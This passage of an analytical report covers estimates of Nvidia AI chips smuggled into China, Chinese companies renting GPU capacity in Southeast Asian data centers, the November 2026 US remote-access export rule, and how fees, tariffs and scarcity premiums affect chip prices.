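| 10 percent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 percent | 612,000 |
| 60 percent | 255,000 |
| 80 percent | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's own diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate produces almost that whole interval. Whether Megaspeed's missing chips reached China matters much less. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the total is about 430,000 if none did and 790,000 if all did.

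Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, influenced by research showing that investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. Detection can take years, as in the Earthmade case, which is not on the list and would add about 3 percent to the alleged total.

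Using a single detection rate for all cases is another simplification, because a company that buys $2.5 billion worth of servers is easier to notice than one that buys ten servers. If investigators had found half of the large-scale diversion but only a tenth of the rest, the same middle values would give about 500,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median. If no other scheme as large as Super Micro's or Megaspeed's exists, the total would be about 370,000.

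### Estimating the total from chips for sale in China

The resale calculation does not depend on what share of diversions is detected. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise, and journalists can count and interview them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips in 2024, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors.

Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. If there were 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, close to the geometric mean of each range, they would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the total to about 146,000. A few very large sellers could push it much higher.

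Epoch AI allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the H20 needed a US license. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips were smuggled into China in those months, including $400 million worth by one company. It described the B200 as the most sought-after model. Restricting the H20, a weaker chip that Chinese companies had been buying legally, seems to have pushed some of them toward stronger chips on the grey market.

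The resale calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with the diversion calculation by repeatedly drawing one possible total from each and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion. The median of these averages is 660,000.

Averaging the two estimates also makes the answer look more certain. The combined interval starts at 290,000, although the separate ones start at 180,000 and 230,000, because a low draw from one is rarely paired with a low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two calculations go wrong for unrelated reasons, but both rely on press investigations, and some of the chips on sale in China may be the ones Company-1 bought. If journalists have exaggerated the trade, both calculations will probably be too high. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the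 true total is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion estimate whose interval starts at 180,000.

A total of 660,000 would account for about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about 3 percent of the world's. It is also about three quarters of the number of chips BIS approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, few of which arrived.

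### CNAS, ChinaTalk and C4ADS

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chipmakers, and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

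Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the China-focused publication ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI compares all three, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
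| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54 percent higher in computing power. The gap is wider in computing power because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips were Blackwells. The estimates support one another less than their similarity suggests, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took the basic method and some of the numbers for its resale calculation from CNAS.

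C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, counted only chips it could find in records. Chinese government documents showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the same average price, about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have contained around 440 chips.

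C4ADS found some 500 chips in records, about one for every thousand in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI could still be right, because a smuggler who labels a server as an adapter leaves no record of a restricted chip, and C4ADS thinks its own count is far too low. The records confirm that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, some with ties to the defense industry, but not that the total is in the hundreds of thousands. The evidence for that total comes mainly from the Super Micro indictment, the reporting on Megaspeed and interviews with sellers.

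### Do sellers profit from not looking?

Nvidia argues that buying smuggled chips is a bad deal. It told AP in March 2026 that it provides no "service or support" for diverted systems. After Lui's arrest, it said that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions. It put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records.

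Refusing support makes a diverted server more expensive to keep running, but the server still works. Chinese buyers evidently accept this, since they have kept paying [more than the official price](#) for smuggled chips.

Critics think sellers have too little reason to check their customers closely. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from Company-1. Shareholders have sued Super Micro, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China. CNAS, in a milder criticism, says that AI chip companies lack the defense industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods, and that they should do much more to check their customers and require their distributors to do the same.

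Inspecting a site may not stop smuggling if the inspectors are checking for something else. A broker reportedly arranged a $120 million purchase of servers with 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company. The order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site, but according to the report, which Epoch AI quotes, they wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled.

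Nvidia probably has less incentive than a server builder to overlook doubts about a customer. While its chips are sold out, Nvidia loses little by refusing an order. A server builder competes with others that sell very similar machines, so if it turns a customer away, a rival may get both the order and the chips. At a gross margin of 10 percent, roughly what Super Micro was earning, $2.5 billion in sales would produce $250 million in gross profit. The salespeople who win such an order also have their own reasons not to question it.

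The indictment offers some support for Super Micro's claim that its controls were genuine, since the defendants would not have needed thousands of fake servers if the compliance staff had been willing to ignore smuggling. But it also describes an auditor who let the customer supply the pictures for the audit.

Insiders often know about violations that auditors can't see. Singapore's investigation of Aperia began with an anonymous tip. CNAS proposes paying for tips, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The maximum fine for diverting $510 million of servers is about $1 billion, so at those rates a warehouse worker who reported the dummy servers could in principle have earned at least $100 million.

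## Data centers abroad: renting the chips that cannot be bought

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them into China by renting them in another country. In *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*, Shilov describes a case reported in June 2025. Four employees of a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying hard drives with tens of terabytes of data. The company had rented 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center to train an AI model. At eight chips per server, it had access to up to 2,400 GPUs.

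Larger companies did the same on a much bigger scale. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved some of their training to Southeast Asia, which a data center executive in Singapore called "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. As US controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026).

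### Who owns, finances and rents the data centers

Often one company owns the building and its power supply, another owns the servers, and a third rents the computing power. Banks lend to the first two based mainly on the rent they expect the third to pay.

Most of the known capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates from Epoch AI's data that three sites there have 94 percent of the computing power at tracked overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the rest is on the Indonesian island of Batam, at a site used by the American company Oracle. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

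These figures depend partly on guesses about who the tenants are. For example, DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

Aolani, a Singapore cloud company founded in late 2023, began renting H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance in February 2025. A year later it had about $100 million worth of hardware and was planning a cluster of 36,000 B200s for ByteDance, worth about $2.5 billion, according to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* (Tom's Hardware). A company needs outside money to grow 25-fold, and lenders are more willing to provide it if a customer as large as ByteDance has agreed to rent the hardware.

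Nvidia also helped through an agreement with Aolani, announced in September 2026, that includes revenue sharing and credit support (Aolani, 2026). Aolani planned to install another 22,000 GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027.

### Why most companies treated renting as lawful

Sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May and added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of it. The guidance did not mention renting.

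ByteDance therefore needed a license to put chips in its own Malaysian data center, but Aolani could buy them without one and rent them to ByteDance. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision.

BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, which also suggested that such deals were lawful. Nvidia said in March 2026 that ByteDance could lawfully use Aolani's planned cluster if Aolani built it in compliance with the export rules. According to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026), Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that AI servers were not on its list of controlled goods and that data centers could rent to anyone.

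The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in May 2026 that BIS could have limited remote access by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, but had not done so. It suggested that the US government might have deliberately left cloud access open to observe Chinese technology companies, preserve American market share and keep the option of restricting access later. Disagreement within the government is another possible explanation. When BIS did restrict renting, it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

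### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The total includes chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented from foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying numbers, in which Chinese companies rent about 1 million of their 4.6 million H100-equivalents (22 percent) in 2026 and would rent 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32 percent) by the end of 2027.

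The total includes the rented chips, so a share of one quarter means that renting adds a third to the computing power Chinese companies have at home. The institute evidently assumed in its 2027 forecast that Chinese companies could keep renting, since it published the forecast along with a call to restrict the practice.

ChinaTalk's November estimate of the rented quantity is similar, at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It puts this at about a fifth of China's total AI computing power, but a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that China rented about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of its total. The share fell mainly because ChinaTalk's estimate of the total rose.

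In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that China could be renting between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower limit counts only the rentals by Chinese companies that journalists and others have reported. The upper limit is all the capacity that anyone could rent. To calculate it, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that leading American AI companies use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million.

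King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, but knows of no cloud company that tells the US government how much it rents to Chinese customers, so nobody outside the industry can check. Even 670,000 is about equal to Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

### The November 2026 limit on renting

BIS released its remote access rule on November 16, 2026. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule was meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third ...".

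The rule's main provision covers data centers everywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a license if it knows advanced chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to covered companies, which are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia and Iran.

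Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s

The 54,000 is National Law Review's approximate TPP for a B300. With Del Sozzo's figure of 56,000, the limit is about 214 B300s. The difference could matter in practice because Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72. Three racks, or 216 chips, have a TPP of 11.7 million by the first figure, just under the limit, and 12.1 million by the second, just over it.

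Either way, the threshold is low. If the 300 servers in Malaysia contained H100s, they had more than three times the permitted amount, and Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s would have more than 100 times the permitted amount. By comparison, the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license.

Whether an operator needs a license depends on how much computing power covered companies can use, whatever the size of the data center. An operator with 5,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to Chinese companies without a license, but not 800. It can't avoid the limit by splitting the 800 between two buildings that share work over a network, because the rule adds up the capacity of such "linked data centers". The rule also counts access through intermediaries, including firms that train models for a covered company, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions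 On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* explains.

BIS expects a chip seller to apply the limit by obtaining the data center's records of who rents the chips and whether a covered company directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those renters. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller therefore has far less room to rely on a customer's signed promise than in the Super Micro case.

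The limit still applies after delivery. An operator that starts renting to Chinese companies a year later needs a license if it exceeds the threshold, even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that were already renting significant amounts to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about 100 more applications a year.

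The rule excludes computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest content, not generate it.

This exclusion could matter a great deal for ByteDance, which needs many chips both to recommend videos and to develop language models. The same GPU can do either job, and an inspector can't tell which one it has done by looking at the server. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 approvals, warned that reading the exclusion broadly would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

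### The license for five countries

The second provision requires sellers to get a license to send advanced chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who rents the chips. BIS says that chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with a prohibited user. Two weeks after the announcement, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in Shanghai had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

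Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. The exemption covers only the destination license. Microsoft could receive chips in Johor without a license, but its supplier would need one if it knew Microsoft planned to rent 1,000 H100s there to Tencent.

| Operator and location | H100s rented to Chinese companies | License because of the destination? | License because of the use? |
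|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor | None | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator in Johor | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| American operator in Johor | None | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American operator in Johor | 1,000 | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| German operator in Germany | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| American operator in Virginia | 1,000 | No | No |

Of the measures in the table, the first places the greatest burden on companies that have nothing to do with China. A Malaysian cloud company that serves only Malaysian hospitals has to wait for a license, while a nearby American competitor does not.

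### Halted shipments, frozen loans and chips for resale

Some companies changed their plans before BIS acted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. It gave the instruction orally and applied it only to new deals. Nvidia also cut its list of authorized buyers in Asia by more than half.

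The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies tried to secure capacity abroad before a rule arrived. One of them, Moonshot, discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe. In early November, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

After the rule took effect, Nvidia told server makers such as Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. People familiar with the halt did not know whether it was temporary. A cloud executive said no one knew how to apply for the new license "while the 90-day clock is ticking". By early December, BIS's news page had no further announcement about the rule.

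Chip sellers also went further than the rule requires. They told cloud companies that they could not buy GPUs if they rented any of them to Chinese customers, according to CNBC reporting summarized in Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. In practice, this eliminates the allowance of 757 H100s that a data center could still have rented to Chinese companies without a license. Sellers risk a penalty if a customer lies about its tenants, and during the shortage they lose little by refusing an order.

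Cloud companies that have already borrowed or bought are in a worse position. Aolani was seeking a $480 million loan to buy GPUs for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. Bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining, and some privately called the loan dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to complete the project within the rules. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, reports that four loans across the region, worth a combined $7.8 billion, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders by late November, but no one had reported a cancellation.

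Operators and brokers have also begun looking for new customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, citing CNBC, reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s that data centers had apparently bought to serve Chinese companies. One seller gave the new restrictions as its reason. The destination license probably makes American buyers especially attractive, because a company in Malaysia now needs US permission to sell its chips to a Malaysian one, while a sale to an American company there can qualify for the exemption.

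Others are keeping their chips and trying to rent them to American customers. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rule may explain only part of this decline, because the price had already been falling in October. Even after the decline, the price was far above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

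For an operator with 1,000 B300s, the lower price costs about $4.6 million a year if customers use every chip around the clock. A month without customers would cost about $5.2 million. An operator that quickly finds a new tenant therefore loses fairly little, but one that has to wait for a license or a buyer could have trouble paying its lenders.

Malaysia probably has the most to lose. Its government has approved about 386 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and AI since 2021. Officials said these plans remained on track because the large American cloud companies qualify for the exemption. Investors were less confident about local operators, and shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian utility that also builds data centers, fell 10.4 percent on November 26.

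On November 30 a Malaysian deputy minister told parliament that the government had instructed data centers with chips of 5 nanometers or finer to follow the US rule. His minister asked Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers so the authorities could check for illegal re-exports. Seventeen months earlier the same ministry had said leasing was a matter for the data centers. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it would take necessary measures, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

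How much Chinese companies lose will depend on the licenses BIS grants and the rentals it fails to detect. ChinaTalk models the effect as a delay in China reaching a given amount of computing power for advanced training. In its model, each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule blocks adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to block roughly half of the rentals. ChinaTalk is not sure that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, partly because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who has long argued for selling chips to Chinese companies.

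### Whether the 2023 rule already covered renting

BIS says some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 license requirement applied to chips "for" a Chinese company. BIS now reads the requirement to include chips in another company's data center if the Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It says companies that broke the requirement should report themselves.

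This older test and the new threshold cover different cases. A data center that rents all of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company is below the new threshold of 12 million TPP but fails the 50 percent test. A data center that rents 10,000 of its 100,000 H100s to Chinese companies passes the 50 percent test, but the rented chips total 13 times the new threshold.

The 50 percent test may be the more alarming one for companies in Southeast Asia, because it could make them liable for past deals. National Law Review describes it as a retroactive prohibition. BIS can point to the word "for", which is broad enough to cover a cluster built for one tenant. But the agency had not publicly read the word this way while the rental business grew, and its general advice on cloud computing suggested the opposite. A company that relied on that advice has a reasonable defense, at least for the years before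 November 2026.

WilmerHale raises a wider doubt about whether Congress has given BIS the power to impose every part of the new rule. BIS's case is strongest for new shipments, since export controls have long depended on how the buyer will use the goods. Its case is weaker for chips already installed. The rule treats a switch to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs permission, but an operator that rented chips to ByteDance before November and continues to do so has not switched uses. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day license would lift.

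BIS's case is harder to make because it earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced the bill, argued that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. If he was right, BIS needed the bill before it could restrict renting itself. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

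Nvidia has warned customers that the bill could give the US government broader control over cloud services. The bill would differ most from the November rule inside the United States, because the rule does not cover chips that have never been exported. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor can still try to rent the same model of chip in a Virginia data center. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* lists this among the rule's remaining loopholes. ChinaTalk expects the government to address it, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS has few tools for restricting remote access to chips that never leave the country.

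## Prices: who pays for the controls

The US government raises the price of AI chips in China in two ways. It charges a fee, which goes to the US Treasury, on some of the sales it permits, such as those of the H200. It also tries to keep stronger chips, such as Nvidia's B300, out of China, so buyers there compete for the few that get through. The extra they pay goes mostly to traders and to companies that already own chips in China.

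### How much of a fee the buyer pays

A seller can recover some of a fee by raising its price, but it will then sell fewer chips. How much it recovers depends on how buyers respond and on what else the seller could do with the chips.

Suppose a seller charges 100 for a chip that costs 25 to make, about the same margin as Nvidia's, and the government starts taking 25 percent of the selling price. At a new price p, the seller keeps 0.75p and spends 25 on production, so its profit per chip is

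0.75p − 25 = 0.75 × (p − 33.3)

A seller that paid no fee but had a unit cost of 33.3 would earn p − 33.3 per unit. The seller that pays the fee earns 0.75 times as much at any given price. Multiplying all profits by 0.75 doesn't change which price is most profitable, so the fee affects the price exactly as a rise in unit cost from 25 to 33.3 would.

If demand is linear, each price increase of 1 reduces sales by the same amount. The most profitable price is then halfway between the unit cost and the lowest price at which nobody would buy. The seller chose 100 when its cost was 25, so that lowest price is 175. With a cost of 33.3, the most profitable price is halfway between 33.3 and 175, or about 104.

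If demand has constant elasticity, each 1 percent increase in price reduces sales by the same percentage, here about 1.33 percent. The most profitable price is then a fixed multiple of the unit cost. Here the multiple is four, so with a unit cost of 33.3, the price rises to about 133.

| | No fee | 25 percent fee, linear demand | 25 percent fee, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the buyer | 100 | 104.2 | 133.3 |
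| Fee per chip | 0 | 26.0 | 33.3 |
| What the seller keeps | 100 | 78.1 | 100 |
| Share of the fee passed through | – | 16 percent | 100 percent |
| Change in chips sold | – | −6 percent | −32 percent |
| Change in the seller's profit | – | −33 percent | −32 percent |

The seller loses about a third of its profit either way. If demand has constant elasticity, the seller passes the whole fee on to buyers and earns as much per chip as before, but it sells a third fewer chips.

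Both calculations assume that the seller can make as many chips as it likes. During a shortage, a chip sold to China is one that another customer can't have. If that customer would pay 100, the Chinese buyer has to pay at least 133.3, because the seller keeps only three quarters of the price, so the Chinese buyer either bears the whole fee or doesn't get the chip.

By contrast, the seller absorbs the entire fee on chips that it has already made and can't sell elsewhere, like most of the H20s that Nvidia wrote off in 2025. The production cost is sunk, so the seller wants the price that brings in the most revenue. That price is the same whether it keeps all of the revenue or three quarters of it.

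### How the government collected 15 percent, then 25 percent

In August 2025, Jensen Huang agreed to give the US government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. AMD agreed to a similar share. But the government had published no rule for collecting the money, and 15 percent of Nvidia's roughly $60 million in licensed H20 sales would have been only about $9 million. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, which made a charge on export sales legally awkward.

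The 25 percent charge on the H200 avoids that difficulty because it is an import tariff. According to The Vanguard USA, the government collects it as the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. An importer normally owes a tariff when the goods enter the country, so Nvidia could owe it before knowing whether Beijing would admit the chips.

Customs officials normally calculate a tariff on the value declared at import, which can be lower than the final selling price, so the tariff may cost Nvidia less than 25 percent of what the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 were all H200s, and the tariff applied to their full price, the government collected about $600 million.

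### What the H200's price reveals

The reported price for Chinese customers was about $27,000 per chip in December 2025, after President Trump had announced the 25 percent charge. If the charge applied to the full price, Nvidia would keep $20,250 per chip. It would have passed on the full charge only if other customers were paying about $20,250 for the same chip. Nvidia doesn't publish what other customers paid, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the charge it passed on.

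Some signs suggest that Nvidia could have charged more for the H200. At $27,000 each, Chinese companies ordered about three times as many as Nvidia had in stock. The H20 sold for $10,000 to $12,000 in September 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025). That is about $4.60 per unit of total processing performance (TPP), compared with $1.70 for the H200.

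Licensed H200s were also cheaper than smuggled ones had been. In March 2025, Chinese traders sold servers with eight H200s for around $250,000, or about $31,000 per chip including the rest of the server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms get Blackwell chips by ordering through nearby countries*.

Kress said in August 2026 that H200 sales to China were lowering Nvidia's gross margin. That could be because Nvidia was absorbing part of the tariff, or because the H200 is an old chip that earns less than new ones everywhere.

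### Why a limit on quantity opens a gap

Suppose the buyers in the linear example are Chinese companies, which would buy 75 chips at the world price of 100. If only 30 chips get into China, the price there rises to 145, where buyers want only 30, so they pay a scarcity premium of 45 per chip over the world price.

A smuggler's profit is the premium minus the cost of freight, false papers and bribes. As long as that profit outweighs the risk of arrest, smugglers have reason to bring in more chips, which lowers the price. A premium that stays high for months therefore suggests that bringing in another chip is difficult or dangerous, but it is a poor guide to how many chips have already arrived.

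The premium on restricted chips in China has varied widely since the controls began. In June 2023, two vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market were asking $20,000 for an A100, double the usual price, according to The Japan Times' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). By 2024, Chinese data centers were renting out servers with eight A100s for $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States, as GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reports. Renting was cheaper in China because so many chips had reached the country.

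Buyers still had to pay extra for newer chips. In March 2025, traders wanted at least $600,000 for a server with eight Blackwells, about twice the official price of the eight chips alone. By July 2025, a server with eight B200s sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) put at about 50 percent above the US price. By the end of 2025, the premium on the newest servers had fallen to roughly 15 percent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought in 280,000 chips that year.

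### Who collects the premium

If Nvidia and the server builders sell at their normal prices to a customer who lies about the destination, the premium goes to the people who buy and move the servers. A trader told the New York Post that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month selling B300s and other AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. That is one anonymous trader's account of other people's income, but the price gap makes it plausible.

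Chinese companies that already own restricted chips also gain. A data center that bought a B300 server for 4 million yuan in late 2025 could sell it a year later for more than five times as much, based on the prices traders were quoting.

A limit on legal sales can also push the market price above the seller's price, and whoever has permission to buy gains the difference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China began admitting some H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, licensing imports case by case. The US government had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. A company that may import H200s at Nvidia's price saves the premium that a competitor without a license has to pay a trader.

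The US Treasury gets very little compared with the premiums that buyers in China pay. A B300 server costs between $550,000 and $1.2 million in the United States and $3 million in China, a premium of $1.8 million to $2.45 million. The premiums on about 250 to 330 such sales would equal the $600 million that the tariff could have raised in the quarter to October.

### The price of a B300 server

The best-documented price in China is that of the B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips. Reuters found that the price had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million in April 2026 (via The Standard, 2026). In June, traders told the Financial Times that it had passed 8 million yuan (Thubron, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*). By October, the Financial Times put it at $2.8 million, against about $600,000 abroad (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia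 targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

The Washington Post found Nvidia B300 servers offered in China for $3 million to $3.4 million in November, compared with US prices of $500,000 to $600,000 (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026). Three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at around 22 million yuan for several weeks, up from about 15 million a few months earlier (Freedom Bunker, *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market*, 2026).

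| Date | Price in China | Price in the US or abroad, from the same report | Ratio | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | Reuters |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | Reuters |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 | Financial Times |
| October 2026 | About 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) | $600,000 | 4.7 | Financial Times |
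| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 6.8 | Washington Post |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 | South China Morning Post |

The ratios depend heavily on the US price, which can't really have fallen from $550,000 to $400,000 between April and June, during a shortage. The reported prices probably aren't comparable, since servers differ in their processors, networking and support contracts, and a large customer with an old order pays less than someone who needs a server next month. The prices of $770,000 to $1.2 million come from third-party listings and vary with the server's manufacturer.

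In late November, a server in China cost 2.5 times as much as in the US, even using the highest US price of $1.2 million, compared with about 1.1 times a year earlier. The premium has clearly grown, but it is uncertain whether buyers in China pay 2.5 or six times the US price.

Some of the Chinese prices are only asking prices. The New York Post could not verify listings of $3 million or more on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and people familiar with the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers. A middleman without a server can ask any price. The resellers' 22 million yuan is better evidence because three people in the trade gave about the same figure, but they also benefit if buyers believe prices are high.

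A bank loan provides some evidence of the high prices. Freedom Bunker relays a Bloomberg report that a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan. The loan comes to about $194,000 per chip, more than a B300 costs in the United States even at the highest listed server price. Banks usually lend less than the security is worth, although this one may also have relied on the borrower's other assets.

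### Older chips, workstation cards and rents

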